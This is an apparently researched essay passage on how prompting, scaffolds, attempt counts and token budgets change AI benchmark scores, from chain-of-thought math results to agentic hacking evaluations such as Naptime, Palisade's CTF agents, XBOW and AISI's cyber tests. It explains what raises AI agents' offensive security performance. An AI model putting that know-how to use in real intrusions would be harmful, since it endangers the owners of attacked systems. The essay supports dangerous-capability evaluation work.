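The estimate was so high because it assumed that only the model's size would change, not its training data or method. The same paper found that having the model write 100 solutions and a second model pick the best helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported a score of 81.5% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, almost eight million times smaller than the estimate. Its developers had trained it on artificial problems with solutions written by GPT-3.5,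 and also used a second model to check its answers. This shows that the forecast was badly wrong, but not that OpenAI's methods had understated GPT-3's abilities, since most of the improvement came from new training.

BIG-Bench, released in 2022, was a much broader test. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed its 204 tasks. One of them writes in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) that scores rose with model size but remained poor, both in absolute terms and compared with human raters. The standard prompt asked only for an answer.

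### Adding steps to the examples

Wei and colleagues changed only the solved examples in the prompt. They wrote eight by hand and used the same eight for all but one of their mathematics benchmarks. The baseline prompt gave only the answer to each example, while the other prompt also included the steps. This is a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's translation test of GPT-3, which changed both the layout and the number of examples.

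The GSM8K scores were:

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion (presumed) | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, and Codex is a model it trained on computer code.

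The answer-only score rose by 13 points from the smallest PaLM model to the largest, while the score with step-by-step reasoning rose by 53. If Google had tested PaLM only with the answer-only prompt, it would have seen much the same weak effect of scale that DeepMind saw with Gopher. Wei and colleagues didn't test Gopher, so the evidence about that model is indirect, but it suggests that scale had been improving the models' mathematical ability in a way that answer-only tests mostly missed.

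The gain held across different wordings of the steps. LaMDA scored 6.5% without steps and 14.3% with the original ones. When two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same examples, it scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse version scored 11.1%. The differences between versions still matter to anyone comparing two models. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a large model can do.

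For PaLM, the elicitation gap between the two prompts is 39 points. The gap would be larger if PaLM were also allowed to write many solutions and the most common answer were taken, which raised its score to 74.4%. PaLM's launch paper already used chain-of-thought prompts, according to the list of earlier work in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), and the 17.9% score was a baseline for comparison. Neither gap therefore measures an error in Google's launch claims.

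### "Let's think step by step"

The worked examples might have taught the models how to solve the problems. Wei and colleagues acknowledged this for their simplest puzzles, such as joining the last letters of several words. In those puzzles, the examples set out the whole procedure, and the model only had to repeat it with new words.

Kojima and colleagues removed the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, then sent the question and the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. They used the same sentence for every task. InstructGPT's results on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, were:

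| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step", no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding one sentence with no information about arithmetic to the prompt produced about four-fifths of the gain from eight worked examples. The model must already have been able to solve most of these problems. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose by a similar amount, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

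Kojima and colleagues tried 16 wordings on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step" did best, scoring 61 points higher than the prompt with no extra sentence. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as adding nothing. Picking the best of 16 can inflate a score, but luck can't explain a gain that large, and the same sentence also worked on other benchmarks. A similar sentence about splitting the problem into steps, which Reynolds and McDonell had suggested in 2021 without measuring its effect, scored 72.2% on MultiArith.

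Some of the other gains came from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, InstructGPT scored 12.7% without steps and 54.8% with them. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower score suggests a problem with the prompt or the marking. When Kojima and colleagues changed the answer-only prompt's closing words to "The answer is", the score without steps rose to 54.3%, which removed nearly all of the apparent benefit of reasoning. On MultiArith, the same change raised the baseline only to 22.7%, so the gain from reasoning remained large.

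### The tasks where models had trailed people

Later in 2022, Suzgun and colleagues, from Google and Stanford, tested prompts with step-by-step worked examples on 23 BIG-Bench tasks where no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. They called this set BIG-Bench Hard.

With step-by-step prompts, PaLM beat the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, InstructGPT on 15 and Codex on 17, as Synced reported in *Google & Stanford Team Applies Chain-of-Thought Prompting to Surpass Human Performance* (2022). Each model scored at least ten percentage points higher than it did with answer-only prompts.

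How much each model improves with step-by-step prompts is better evidence of their effect than the number of tasks passed. The tasks were chosen because a group of models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, had done badly on them. Published descriptions of that group don't mention Codex, so some of its 17 successes may reflect a different model as well as a different prompt. Choosing tasks this way also makes some improvement likely on a retest, through luck alone. Neither problem affects a comparison of two prompts on the same model and questions.

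Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues at Stanford reran both prompts on Codex in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). Their scores closely matched the published ones on every task except word sorting. They also found mistakes in the worked examples for at least three tasks. One example gave −61 × −3 as 123.

They then rewrote all the examples with wrong reasoning but correct final answers. With these, Codex did almost as well as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone. The examples seem to have mainly prompted the model to write steps, much as a few translated sentences got GPT-3 to translate. But this doesn't mean Codex could reach correct answers through nonsensical steps of its own. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions with correct answers, they found nearly all the reasoning sound.

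The content of the examples can still matter. Kojima and colleagues gave InstructGPT worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, then asked it MultiArith problems. It scored 27%, compared with 78.7% when given the single sentence and no examples. The examples may have led it to give the wrong kind of answer.

BIG-Bench Hard is also an imperfect test of reasoning. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* that 8 of the older benchmark's 23 tasks have only two possible answers, which makes guessing effective. Some tasks also have shortcuts. In one about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle. A model can therefore score higher than the average human rater on some tasks without doing all the reasoning their names suggest.

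### Where steps did not help

Step-by-step prompting lowered most small models' scores on GSM8K, including those of the smallest PaLM and InstructGPT models in the table of Wei and colleagues' results. These models wrote fluent but illogical solutions and often never reached an answer that the marking program could read. A model may also carry an early mistake through the rest of its solution.

Google saw the same pattern on BIG-Bench Hard with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on many tasks with instructions. According to *UL2* (2022), writing out steps raised the 540-billion-parameter version's score from 57.9% to 66.3%, but lowered the 62-billion-parameter version's score from 47.5% to 44.9%. On MMLU, it lowered both versions' scores by nearly three points. DeepMind also tested Gopher on MMLU, so writing out steps would not necessarily have raised all of Gopher's scores.

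Even large models gained little on easy problems. The largest PaLM model solved 94.1% of one-step arithmetic problems with or without steps. On a test of common sense, steps lowered InstructGPT's score from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex's from 82.3% to 77.9%. On BIG-Bench Hard, Schaeffer and colleagues found that Codex's gains came mainly from algorithmic tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions. Its gains on ordinary language tasks were small, and its score fell on some of them.

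Models sometimes set up the right calculation but got the arithmetic wrong. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, often did this on SVAMP, another set of word problems. It scored 10.1% when it gave only answers and 12.5% when it wrote out steps, but 28.3% when Wei and colleagues had a program recalculate the equations in its solutions. A tester who didn't use such a program would have concluded that writing out steps hardly helped.

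In their 2022 survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Huang and Chang suggest that poor scores on multi-step problems may partly reflect too little exploration of what the models can do. They also cite work in which GPT-3 and another large model, BLOOM, struggled with planning problems that people find easy. They argue that prompts can bring out reasoning, but that solving tasks beyond a model's current abilities requires changing the model or its training.

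### Who ran the new tests

Wei and colleagues all worked at Google, Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google, and Suzgun and colleagues at Google and Stanford. DeepMind, which had trained Gopher, had the same parent company as Google. Much of the work that changed the early picture therefore came from a developer testing its own models alongside a rival's, and was independent mostly in its method.

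The results don't suggest that Google favoured its own model, PaLM, though it had an interest in making PaLM look good. On GSM8K, step-by-step prompting raised the score of OpenAI's Codex by 43 points and PaLM's by 39, and Codex ended with the higher score. Codex also outscored PaLM on BIG-Bench Hard. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed this when they plotted the published data, and remarked that Suzgun and colleagues had not mentioned it.

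Outsiders could check results only for models they could access. Schaeffer and colleagues could send prompts to Codex and InstructGPT but not to PaLM, and they could afford to test only one model. They confirmed the results for the OpenAI model they tested, but the PaLM results still depended on tests by people with access to Google's systems.

### Reasoning as a setting

Developers later began training models to reason without a special prompt. Huang and Chang describe an early method in which a model writes solutions and researchers train it on those that reach the right answer. Such training is probably why the prompt's wording made so little difference to GPT-5 in Ku's tests.

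Leading models had passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025, so Kazemi and colleagues replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one. The best general-purpose model averaged 23.9% on the new set, and the best model trained specifically for reasoning averaged 54.2%. With the harmonic mean, an average that heavily penalises a very low score on any task, the figures were 9.8% and 44.8%. These were different models, so reasoning alone may not explain the gap. General-purpose models can also write out steps, so the scores don't compare answer-only with step-by-step replies.

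For most leading models, the old elicitation gap has largely closed under normal settings, but it returns when a tester switches reasoning off. In Ku's law-school test, which compared the same models with reasoning on and off, scores fell by up to 8 points without it. This is smaller than PaLM's 39-point gap, but it matters because these models were already doing very well. A model that drops from 98% to 90% makes five times as many mistakes. The effect could be larger on problems that need longer calculations than law-school questions do.

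A tight limit on reply length, like Mehta's 24 tokens, can have much the same effect as switching reasoning off. A reasoning model that reaches the limit while still working may return no answer, and if the marking program counts this as wrong, the score will understate what the model can do. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether this happened, and many papers don't state the reasoning setting.

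## Tools and agent software in tests of hacking ability

Writing out its reasoning lets a model build on earlier steps, but doesn't show whether those steps work. Someone solving a hacking exercise types a command, reads what the computer returns and decides what to try next. A model can do this only through a scaffold, which is software that runs the model's commands and returns the output.

Many tests of hacking ability use capture-the-flag exercises, or CTFs. Each is a practice system with a deliberate weakness and a hidden string of text, the flag, which the solver submits as proof of success. *InterCode* (2023) turned 100 of these exercises into a benchmark for language models. It describes solving them as a process of trial and error, in which people and models can rarely succeed in a single attempt.

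Suppose an exercise takes five steps and the model gets each step right 70% of the time. If it has to write all five steps in one reply, it succeeds 0.7⁵, or 17%, of the time. With three independent replies, it has a 42% chance of getting at least one right. If agent software lets the model see whether each step worked and try it up to three times, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the whole exercise 87% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because real steps are not independent and a model may misread an error message. But a single-reply test measures whether the model can write a complete solution without seeing any results, which human hackers rarely have to do.

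### Meta's test and Project Naptime

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) presents a set of security tests that Meta built and ran on its own and other companies' models. In some tests, the model had to exploit a weakness in a short program. Meta generated most of these programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers.

In tests by Bhatt and colleagues, the model received a program's source code and had to reply in JSON with only the input that would trigger the program's weakness. It could not run the program or write any reasoning. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4 because GPT-4 did not support JSON output. Most models scored zero on one group of tests, in which the input had to overflow the space the program had set aside for it. The researchers concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack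 and defense in their present states".

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reran two groups of these tests with a scaffold called Naptime. It gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter and a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. The model could reason at length and take up to 16 steps per attempt. Naptime also automatically checked whether each attempt had succeeded, so the model could make many attempts and keep one that worked.

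They announced that the top score had risen from 0.05 to 1.00 on the overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a group called advanced memory corruption, in which the model had to make a program crash. Their detailed results for GPT-4 Turbo show what lay behind these figures:

| Test and setup | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
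| Overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption with a shortcut removed, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption with a shortcut removed, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

GPT-4 Turbo earned both announced scores on the overflow tests, but the perfect score took ten attempts. More attempts alone can't explain the improvement, because 20 attempts with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20. The solutions from those 20 attempts also earned only half marks, which a model could get by chance if it picked an input of roughly the right length.

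However, Naptime gave the model tools and also let it reason before answering. Glazunov and Brand reported no run with reasoning but without tools. Writing out its reasoning steps had raised PaLM's mathematics score by 39 points, so some of the rise from 0.02 to 0.71 may have come from reasoning alone.

The other announced improvement, from 0.24 to 0.76, is a much less direct comparison. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.76 after 20 attempts, but it had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper, so the 0.24 must be another model's score. Glazunov and Brand had also changed the test by adding a tool that makes memory errors crash a program reliably. With Meta's prompt, that change alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.16 to 0.32.

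Naptime's developers then noticed that many of the programs contained an unintended shortcut, a check that crashed on almost any unusual input. With the shortcut removed and 20 attempts for both setups, Naptime raised the score from 0.32 to 0.55, a gain of 23 points and less than half of the 52 they had announced. With a single attempt, Naptime barely helped GPT-4 Turbo and lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22.

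Meta's overflow scores therefore greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do, but the retest did not overturn Meta's practical conclusion. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers. Each exercise contains a bug that the solver always reaches in the same way, whereas much of the work in real software is deciding where to look.

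*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's next set of tests, came out that July and cited Naptime's gains. It still tested exploitation on toy programs, and listed the lack of tools and more complex agent designs as a limitation. Its summary nevertheless states that language models "still don't provide dramatic uplift" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Unlike the April conclusion, this one at least appeared alongside the limitation.

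### The same beginner exercises at 29% and 95%

Google DeepMind's tests let its Gemini 1.0 models type commands into a Linux-style shell rather than limiting them to a single reply, according to Google's report *Gemini* (2023). The models solved various entry-level exercises but struggled with those that needed longer exploration and planning. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the detailed results in March 2024, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of the 81 exercises in InterCode, which come from a practice site for high-school students. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) notes that the largest version, Ultra, only narrowly beat Lemur-70B-Chat, an open model.

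In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, solved 81 of 85 exercises from the same set. They contrasted their 95% success rate with DeepMind's 29%. But they ran only OpenAI models, mainly GPT-4o, which came out after Gemini 1.0, so the two results differ in model as well as method.

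Their own baseline separates the two. They first ran GPT-4o in InterCode's original scaffold, which allowed ten commands per exercise, showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. They then improved the scaffold over several weeks:

| GPT-4o's setup | Attempts | Exercises solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Original scaffold | 10 | 43 (51%) |
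| Improved scaffold, GPT-4o plans | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| Improved scaffold, o1-preview plans | 5 | 81 (95%) |

GPT-4o alone scored 62 points higher in its best setup (the third row) than in its worst. Allowing more attempts accounted for 20 of those points, and the new scaffold added the other 42 with half as many attempts. Using OpenAI's o1-preview as a stronger planning model raised the number of exercises solved by only two.

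The improvements were all simple. The new scaffold showed the model its full history and longer outputs, installed programs the model had tried to use, and had the model write a short thought before each command. It also raised the limit to 30 turns. Under the old limit, agents had often found the flag but run out of turns before submitting it, which counted as a failure.

Turtayev and colleagues also undid the changes one at a time. The agent solved four fewer exercises when they cut the turns back to ten, and three fewer when they removed the planning step. The largest drop from any change to the software was eight exercises, when they replaced OpenAI's structured output format with InterCode's original way of reading commands from the reply. So even in an interactive test, a model can lose marks because the software misreads its output, much as Phi-4 did with the JSON prompt.

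The experiment does not show how much DeepMind underestimated Gemini 1.0, because Turtayev and colleagues never ran Gemini in their scaffold. Gemini might not have improved as much as GPT-4o did, even though their scores in the original setup were close, at 29% and 31%. On Project Zero's overflow tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored almost the same without tools, but with Naptime and 20 attempts Flash reached 0.26 and Pro 0.99.

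The choice of exercises explains little of the contrast with DeepMind's result. Palisade and DeepMind both left out exercises that no longer worked or needed images. Even if DeepMind had counted 85 exercises, as Palisade did, and Gemini had solved four more, Gemini's score would have been only 33%. The choice matters more for Palisade's comparison with EnIGMA, an earlier and more elaborate agent that had solved 72 of all 100 exercises. If all 72 were among Palisade's 85, EnIGMA's score on those would be 85%, and the difference between the two agents could be 10 points instead of 23.

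The 95% score probably overestimates performance on new exercises. The team refined its scaffold on the same exercises it used for the final score, a mistake that a held-out set prevents. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two, which suggested to the researchers that the exercises were easy, but they could not rule out memorisation. Still, nine exercises are far fewer than the 53 that separate GPT-4o's first and third rows, and any memorised answers would have been available to the old scaffold too.

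### GPT-5 and its predecessor

By August 2025, OpenAI was testing its models with a capable scaffold on a Linux machine with common security tools, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI ran more than 100 CTF exercises 16 times each and estimated the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. It concluded that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, performed about as well as its predecessor, o3, and added that better scaffolding could raise the results substantially.

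OpenAI also built five simulated networks that a model had to work through from start to finish. In 30 attempts at each, gpt-5-thinking completed none of them without hints. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini completed one network twice. OpenAI thought this was probably because gpt-5-thinking's runs tended to be shorter. If so, the larger model may have stopped too early, and a prompt or scaffold that kept it working might have raised its score.

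With success rates this low, whether a model seems able to do a task can depend on the number of attempts. ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI product, failed the easiest network in all 16 attempts when OpenAI first tested it, but later solved it once in 30 attempts. A model with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail all 16 attempts 58% of the time.

The system card also includes a result that fits poorly with OpenAI's comparison. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the model separately, gave it 50 turns per challenge and used methods meant to bring out its full ability. In these tests, gpt-5-thinking solved several challenges that o3 had failed and did better on those that both could solve. But it solved none of the four hard challenges, and Pattern Labs expected it to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

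A week after the launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported much stronger results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, sells automated security testing. In its system, a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents, which use tools designed for language models, and programs check each finding. When the company switched to GPT-5, the pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%. On real websites and services, the system broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

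The 55% came from the same XBOW agent running on a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models. XBOW changed the model but kept the scaffold, so the 24 points measure how much better GPT-5 was than those models inside XBOW's system. To measure GPT-5's elicitation gap, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same benchmark in an ordinary scaffold like OpenAI's. In the post, XBOW presents the result as ability that OpenAI's tests had missed, but also says it does not dispute OpenAI's assessment.

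A comparison with o3 would have tested OpenAI's claim more directly. De Moor and Ziegler write that they "didn't get much joy out of o3" but give no figures. If o3 did poorly in XBOW's agent and GPT-5 did well, then two models that performed similarly in OpenAI's scaffold performed very differently in XBOW's. They point to GPT-5's ability to write long, correct sequences of commands, which might matter more in a scaffold built for exploration than it did in OpenAI's exercises. XBOW had a commercial reason to publicise the result, and outsiders can't rerun its internal benchmark.

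In November 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) provided evidence from outside both companies. The researchers, also from Palisade, entered GPT-5 in three live hacking contests whose organisers had written new exercises, so it could not have memorised the answers. It finished 25th of 368 teams in the hardest contest, and 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518 in the other two. The researchers used a very simple scaffold, either running OpenAI's coding agent Codex or pasting each exercise into ChatGPT with a short request to solve it.

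With ChatGPT, a person did part of the scaffold's work by passing files and error messages back and forth. ChatGPT sometimes gave a wrong solution and corrected it after the person sent back the error. The ranks also sound more impressive than the total of ten exercises solved across all three contests. The three solutions the researchers describe in detail came from GPT-5 Pro, which uses extra computation on each request, whereas OpenAI's published hacking results cover the ordinary reasoning models.

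Reworr and colleagues showed that GPT-5 could solve some exercises that more than 90% of human teams had failed, without a specialised system like XBOW's. But they did not enter its predecessor, o3, so their results can't show whether GPT-5 was better. The best evidence that it was better is still Pattern Labs' comparison in OpenAI's own system card.

### Does the ability belong to the model or the system?

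Critics of such retests object that they credit the model with work that the scaffold does. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, for example, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine vulnerabilities in a small program and built a system around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters. The system found all nine. When they removed the hand-built parts, including a pattern detector and a collection of prepared test inputs, the model could not trigger any of them, which shows that it had contributed almost nothing. The system's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on other software, because they had refined it on the same nine vulnerabilities.

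The same objection is much weaker against Naptime, because Glazunov and Brand put four models in the same scaffold. Their scores on the overflow tests, with 20 attempts in both setups, were:

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

GPT-4 Turbo gained much more from Naptime's tools than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained almost nothing, so the tools did not solve the exercises by themselves. They helped only a model that could decide which part of the code to inspect, write a working script and understand the debugger's output. This difference did not show up in Meta's format, where the two models had no tools and scored almost the same.

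Part of the weaker models' difficulty still came from the prompt. Meta's and Naptime's prompts both left out that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence explaining this, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

The word "scaffold" covers software with very different roles. A debugger and a shell are general tools that human specialists also use, and they contain no information about the solution. A detector that already recognises the planted weaknesses supplies much of the solution. Evaluators can estimate how much the scaffold contributes by running the system with a much weaker model, or with no model. If the score hardly changes, most of it comes from the scaffold.

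The usual reply to the objection is that attackers will use scaffolds too, so a test of whether a model could help cause harm should cover the model together with any software that an attacker could plausibly get or build. This is right, and it makes a single-reply test a poor basis for reassurance, but it doesn't justify counting every scaffold. Palisade's changes took weeks and used familiar methods, so many attackers could copy them. XBOW is a specialised company that built its own platform, and only a well-funded group could be expected to build something similar.

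The right test setup also depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. If a developer wants to know how much harm a release could add, it should compare the new model with the best model attackers can already get, using the same strong scaffold for both. XBOW's comparison has roughly this form, although it can't reveal GPT-5's elicitation gap. In the system that Riegler and colleagues built, withholding the small model would have prevented almost nothing, because the rest of the software found the weaknesses without it.

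### When a better scaffold changes little

Some comparisons have found little or no benefit from a more sophisticated scaffold. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their models. For each combination of model and scaffold, METR measured the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. It then repeatedly resampled the results to see how often each scaffold would score higher.

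With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop of actions and results in 50.7% of the resamples, nearly an even split. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, whereas its tests give the agent no user to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, though there was no user to reply. METR also acknowledged that its adapted versions of both products were still rough and that a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might have done better in Codex. In some runs, METR's scoring software rejected correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore them.

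*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in several open coding scaffolds and found that each model's pass rates differed by no more than 8 points across them. The number of tokens used per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40. With a tight token budget, a less efficient scaffold could therefore look much worse at solving the tasks.

Other recent tests found larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on general office-assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points when runs affected by a software fault were left out, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. The difference for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points, some of which is probably noise.

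On the harder tasks, Opus, the strongest Anthropic model tested, depended on scaffolds the most, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend on them less. The simplest scaffold had different web tools from the other two, so not all of the 28 points came from how the agents organised their work.

These findings are compatible if most of the gain comes from giving a model working tools, enough turns and readable results. Meta's prompt lacked all three, and InterCode's original scaffold was short of turns and readable output. METR's scaffolds and the commercial agents already provided them, which left less to gain. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similar pattern over time. On the software benchmark SWE-bench, the best outside scaffold beat a minimal agent by almost 40% in late 2024, and the gap has since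 shown signs of narrowing. The institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the benchmark had become too easy.

None of these comparisons focused on hacking, where the right specialist tools may matter more than in ordinary programming. Better access to tools consistently raised scores on the institute's own hacking tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. A null result for two good general scaffolds therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from one built for security work.

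### How evaluators report scaffolds

Some evaluators now run several scaffolds and publish the best scaffold's result. The security company Irregular does this for FrontierCyber, a set of 197 tasks in which a model must break into current, widely used software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of the strongest scaffold in each of four difficulty bands. GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, solved 19 of the 197 tasks and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a database system and several mobile phones. Irregular worked with OpenAI on these tests and ran the model without the public version's safeguards.

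Reporting the best scaffold's score suits a test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker would also keep whichever scaffold worked best. Like picking the best of many prompts, this can inflate the score slightly. If four scaffolds each have a true success rate of 10% on 197 tasks, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 12% on average. Overestimating a dangerous ability is the more cautious error, and luck in choosing a scaffold can't explain a working attack on a real phone.

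The rule for counting successes can matter just as much. Irregular reports two success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol on another of its benchmarks, which tests long operations with many stages. The model solved 7 of 11 scenarios (64%) at least once, but only 28% of its attempts succeeded. The 64% is more relevant if an attacker can fail repeatedly without being noticed, and the 28% if the attacker gets only one chance.

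A best-scaffold score is less useful for comparing models, since each may have had a different scaffold. *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security flaws, instead runs every model in the same two scaffolds, which shows how much the choice of scaffold changes each model's score. The UK's AI Security Institute uses one simple scaffold for its main series of hacking results and acknowledges that this and its token cap make the figures artificially low.

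Evaluators also need to know why an agent failed. Several governments' AI institutes jointly tested agents on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF exercises, varying the prompts and removing tools. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) lists what they looked for in the records of each run, including missing files, badly formed commands and agents that declared a task impossible and gave up. A missing file is a fault in the test, so an evaluator who counts it as the model's failure will underestimate the model's ability. An agent that gives up early is harder to classify, because a different prompt might have kept it working.

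## How much computation the model is allowed

The tester limits the tokens, turns, time or money an agent can use on each run. If an agent reaches the limit while it is still making progress, the marking program records the same failure as it would for an agent that couldn't begin the task. METR found little difference between good general-purpose scaffolds, so for the newest agents this limit is probably now the setting that most affects their scores.

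An agent can quickly use up a limit of a few million tokens. At every turn, the model rereads the history of the run, and a cap on total tokens counts this reading as well as what the model writes. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history, the first turn uses 1,000, the second 2,000, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 million after 70 turns. Some scaffolds slow this growth through compaction, in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older parts of the history.

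Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its main series of hacking results. According to a footnote in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded under the cap on every attempt at five of the six tasks that would take a human expert more than eight hours. It also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, so the cap had caused its failures on that task. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, because without it the latest models solve so many tasks that their results can't be told apart.

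With a budget of b tokens, a model's expected score is the probability that a run would succeed within b tokens if nobody stopped it. Plotting this probability against b gives the capability curve, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the published score is a lower bound on what the model could score with more tokens. A tester can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by noting when each run succeeded. This assumes that the model would have worked in the same way under a tighter limit, but a model that knew it had a small budget might skip some checks and finish sooner.

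A cap affects the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* identified the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. That run generally needed more tokens on tasks that take a skilled person longer. AISI fitted a power law with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0, which means a task twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise faster than the fitted power law, so they are only a loose guide, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

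One of AISI's longest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 2.5 million, strong and weak models would all have had a completion rate of zero.

### Hacking tests with larger budgets

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results from much longer runs. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Earlier models had tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly increased the cost. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

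Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, already four times AISI's standard cap, would have recorded those tasks as ones no tested model could solve.

AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But the older and newer models had the same type of scaffold, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models.

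The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that it can complete at a given success rate. AISI's hacking series requires 80% success, while METR usually uses 50%. AISI later reported that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase in budget raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain. In May 2026, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation from shorter ones.

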